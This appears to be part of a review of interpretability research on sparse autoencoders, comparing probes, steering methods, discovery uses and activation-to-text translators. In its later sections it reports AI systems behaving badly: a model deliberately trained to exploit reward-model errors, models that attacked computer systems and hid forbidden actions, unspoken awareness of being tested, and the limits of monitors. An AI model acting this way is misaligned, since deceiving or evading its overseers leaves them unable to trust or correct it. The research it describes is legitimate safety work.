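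These results seemed to conflict with a 2024 report from Bricken and others at Anthropic, in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. Those SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and then gave the baseline a similar advantage with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

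| What the SAE probe reads | What the baseline reads | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2 |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6 |
| Either, whichever validates better | Either, whichever validates better | 8.7 |

Most of the apparent gain came from reading the whole text, which doesn't require an SAE. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAEs repeatedly looked promising during the project until the team worked hard on a baseline, and then the improvement disappeared.

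Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released over about 14 months. Newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Steering with SAEs, prompts and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detection and steering. They used descriptions of 500 latents as concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote example texts with and without each concept. The detection test included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For example, if the concept were riverbanks, a difficult negative could be a text about a savings bank.

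For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it counts as 0 if any rating is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly and ignores the question scores 0, however strongly it expresses the concept.

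| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) | Concepts on which it steers better than the SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | – | 0.615 | 82.5 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
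| SAE, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

The percentages in the last column count ties as half a win. Difference in means, about the simplest method possible, subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as w. With only 144 labeled examples per concept, it beat the SAE on both tasks. SAEs also did poorly at detection when Wu and colleagues made the concepts rare, with about 1% positive examples.

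Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to choose a latent, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs often had a suitable latent, but it was not the one whose automatically written description named the concept. Word counts did almost as well without using the model's activations, which suggests that many of the concepts amounted to the presence of particular words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tended toward such shallow concepts.

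However, choosing a better latent did not improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that is useful for detecting a concept may not make the model write about it.

Later work has used this distinction to answer AxBench. In 2025, Arad and others proposed an "output score" to find latents that affect what the model writes, and reported much better steering after removing latents with low scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) combine this score with descriptions based on human labels. The labels come from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measure the share of a post's tokens on which the latent is active and check how well a high share predicts each tag.

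Jørgensen and Hansen score each match between a latent and a tag by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of posts the latent picks out that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts it picks out), adjusted for how common the tag is. A latent that responded to a single baseball term might have a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.1. Its F1 before the adjustment would be only 0.18, so it would not count as a baseball latent. They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then keep the 50 best matches.

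With latents chosen this way, SAE steering comes close to LoRA on the AxBench scale, though it still trails prompting. This shows that AxBench underestimated what some latents can do. But steering with the 50 best matches is much easier than steering toward whatever concept a user needs, because the SAE may have no good latent for that concept. The method also relies on labeled text, so it loses part of the SAE's advantage of not needing labels.

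Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison with prompting arguably unfair, because developers train models specifically to follow instructions. For someone who just wants a poem about baseball, the easiest method that works is still the best one. The objection matters more when a prompt is not enough, for example when a user is trying to talk the model out of its instructions. AxBench measures how well an answer includes a concept, not how hard the steering is to override, so it can't show which method is better in that case.

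### Harmful requests in disguise

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described training probes to recognize prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful, a task that mattered to the company. The probes had to work on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data.

The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful. The researchers expected SAE probes to do well on this test because a few clear concepts, such as danger or violence, should carry over to new prompts better than a mixture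 of thousands of numbers.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the probes based on SAE latents. It had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. Probes based on one latent couldn't fit the training examples well. Those with about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

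Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have made the reconstruction look almost perfect.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the remaining information didn't help more. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts, or it may have had equally clear latents for accidental patterns in the training prompts, in which case nothing in training a sparse probe would have favored the relevant latents. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Even a perfect SAE might then do worse than a linear probe, and the team said they were less sure than before that a perfect SAE should do better.

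The DeepMind team nevertheless decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Their own result would not have been enough to justify this, but they also considered the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, and a 2024 study by Farrell and others in which SAEs were no better than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The team reasoned that any one task might suit SAEs badly, but that if SAEs were a large step forward, tasks where they win should be easier to find. They advised researchers who continue with SAEs to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the flaws that limit SAEs in practice. They cited Matryoshka SAEs as an example of encouraging progress.

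The team did find its SAEs useful for spotting a flaw in the data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data before training its final probes, so the linear probe's excellent result was partly due to the SAE.

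### When nobody knows what to look for

The question-mark latent is an example of what *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues SAEs are most useful for, which is discovering unknown concepts. In the detection and steering tests, the researchers named the concept in advance. That suits a probe, which can learn from examples of the concept, but nobody can collect examples of a concept they haven't thought of. Peng and colleagues therefore argue that SAEs' failures with known concepts are weak evidence of how well they discover unknown ones.

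Their main evidence is a method that Movva and others developed for generating hypotheses from text. Suppose a publisher has thousands of headlines, knows how many readers clicked on each one and wants to find out what attracts them. The method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
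3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, for example as "protests or actions of dissent". The description becomes a hypothesis about what readers click on.

This test had proper baselines, including asking a language model for hypotheses directly, topic models, counts of short phrases, and the same method without the SAE. The last is especially informative because it isolates what the SAE contributes. The SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. Movva, who helped develop the method, also co-wrote the position paper defending SAEs.

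An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work. Suppose a latent for protests is active on only 60% of headlines about protests. It would miss the other 40% if used as a detector, but it can still give a researcher the idea of looking at protests. The researcher can then have people or a language model mark every headline about protests and check the number of clicks without using the SAE again. That check needs new headlines, because if 1,000 latents had no real connection with clicks, about 50 would still pass a test at the usual 5% significance level.

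Researchers have used the same approach to study language models. Peng and colleagues describe a project in which researchers searched data collected to train assistants for features that predicted which responses human raters preferred. They found that the raters often favored toxic responses. Lindsey and others at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model's activity.

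Auditing games test discovery more directly, because the organizers know the answer and the investigators don't. In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use to train assistants. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behavior and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. The game showed that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much they added, because the teams that had them also had the training data.

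The main objection to the discovery argument is that simpler methods can often find the same things. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, even though it mainly responded to periods. It worked because the dataset was flawed, in that the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space. But when the researchers ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation, so it would have revealed the same flaw.

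But they found that flaw with the SAE first, so they knew what to look for when they turned to the probe. The DeepMind team thought it might never have noticed the question marks using only linear probes. A probe's ability to detect a flaw doesn't show that researchers would have thought to look for it.

In one case, an SAE had a measurable advantage over a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority vote differed from the official label on 25%. A linear probe also identified mislabeled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote differed from the label. This is probably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels, while the SAE was trained without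 labels.

Peng and colleagues accept that some people will still consider detection and steering more important, and they don't claim that SAEs can never do well at them. The evidence for discovery is promising, but there is less of it than the evidence against SAE probes, which covers more than 100 datasets. Hypothesis generation is the best-supported use, because researchers compared the SAE with a full set of alternatives on a task where nobody supplied the answer.

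### Tools that put activations into words

In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team announced a broader change. It had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems, and it would measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems.

Anthropic's team changed its priorities in a similar way. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into readable parts, but now puts more weight on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while the need for partial answers has grown. Recent models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when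 it acted. Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

Translating activations into text has turned out to be easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

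Like an SAE, this tool is trained on reconstruction, so its training measure is again a proxy. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The two copies could in principle converge on wording that encodes an activation well enough to keep reconstruction error low but misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions in other ways.

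The first test was whether the descriptions contained facts the model could have worked out from its context, such as a user's occupation. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative on such tests as training went on. This is useful evidence, but a language model that only read the conversation might also guess the occupation, and the descriptions are most valuable when they reveal something that the text does not.

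The researchers found such cases when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it hadn't said so. They checked the audit's findings with independent methods, including other interpretability tools and changes to the prompt. For example, if a description attributes the model's behavior to a detail in the prompt, changing that detail should change the behavior.

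In their most demanding test, which resembles the auditing game, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translator did better than the baselines, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. This comparison addresses how much the tool adds, a question the earlier game left open. The test's weakness is that people designed the faults, and a fault that arises by accident may be harder to recognize.

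Comparisons of other readout tools have so far been narrower. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which estimates how activations at a given layer affect later output and uses this estimate to list the concepts represented there. They judge it by how reliably it reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. If a question asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, a good lens should show "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". The J++ lens did this better than two earlier versions. As with SAEBench, this comparison ranks tools of one kind but doesn't show whether they beat a different kind of tool.

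Anthropic already uses translation tools as the basis for some of its monitors, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A monitor has to meet a much higher standard than a tool used to aid an investigation. Suppose one response in 10,000 is a real problem, and a monitor catches 90% of these but flags 1% of the harmless responses. Out of a million responses, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An investigator with a single suspicious case can tolerate a tool that is sometimes wrong, because they have time to check each lead.

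### What a short list of tasks can miss

Judging interpretability tools by their usefulness can be misleading, because researchers can only choose tasks they already know how to score, and a tool may fail at these for reasons unrelated to whether it describes the model correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues make this point about their own study. Even a list of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage, so losing to a linear probe doesn't prove that an SAE found the wrong concepts. This matters to someone deciding whether SAEs are a good way to study how models work, though not to someone who just needs a detector.

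Basic research can also change which tools people need. Researchers developed SAEs because they concluded that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this conclusion rested on a misreading of early evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in its last layer, but Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also claims that most neurons in today's language models are understandable, including in models with trillions of parameters.

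Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study networks directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. Researchers who ranked SAEs on a benchmark of detection or steering would not have arrived at this hypothesis, because they would already be assuming that SAEs are needed. The new priorities of Lindsey's team still include some work of this kind, in the form of basic research on how models think and generalize.

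The hypothesis can be tested in the same way as SAEs, with neurons as the baseline. In an early comparison from 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger found that the latents of public SAEs for GPT-2 small were worse than the model's own neurons at separating different facts about a city.
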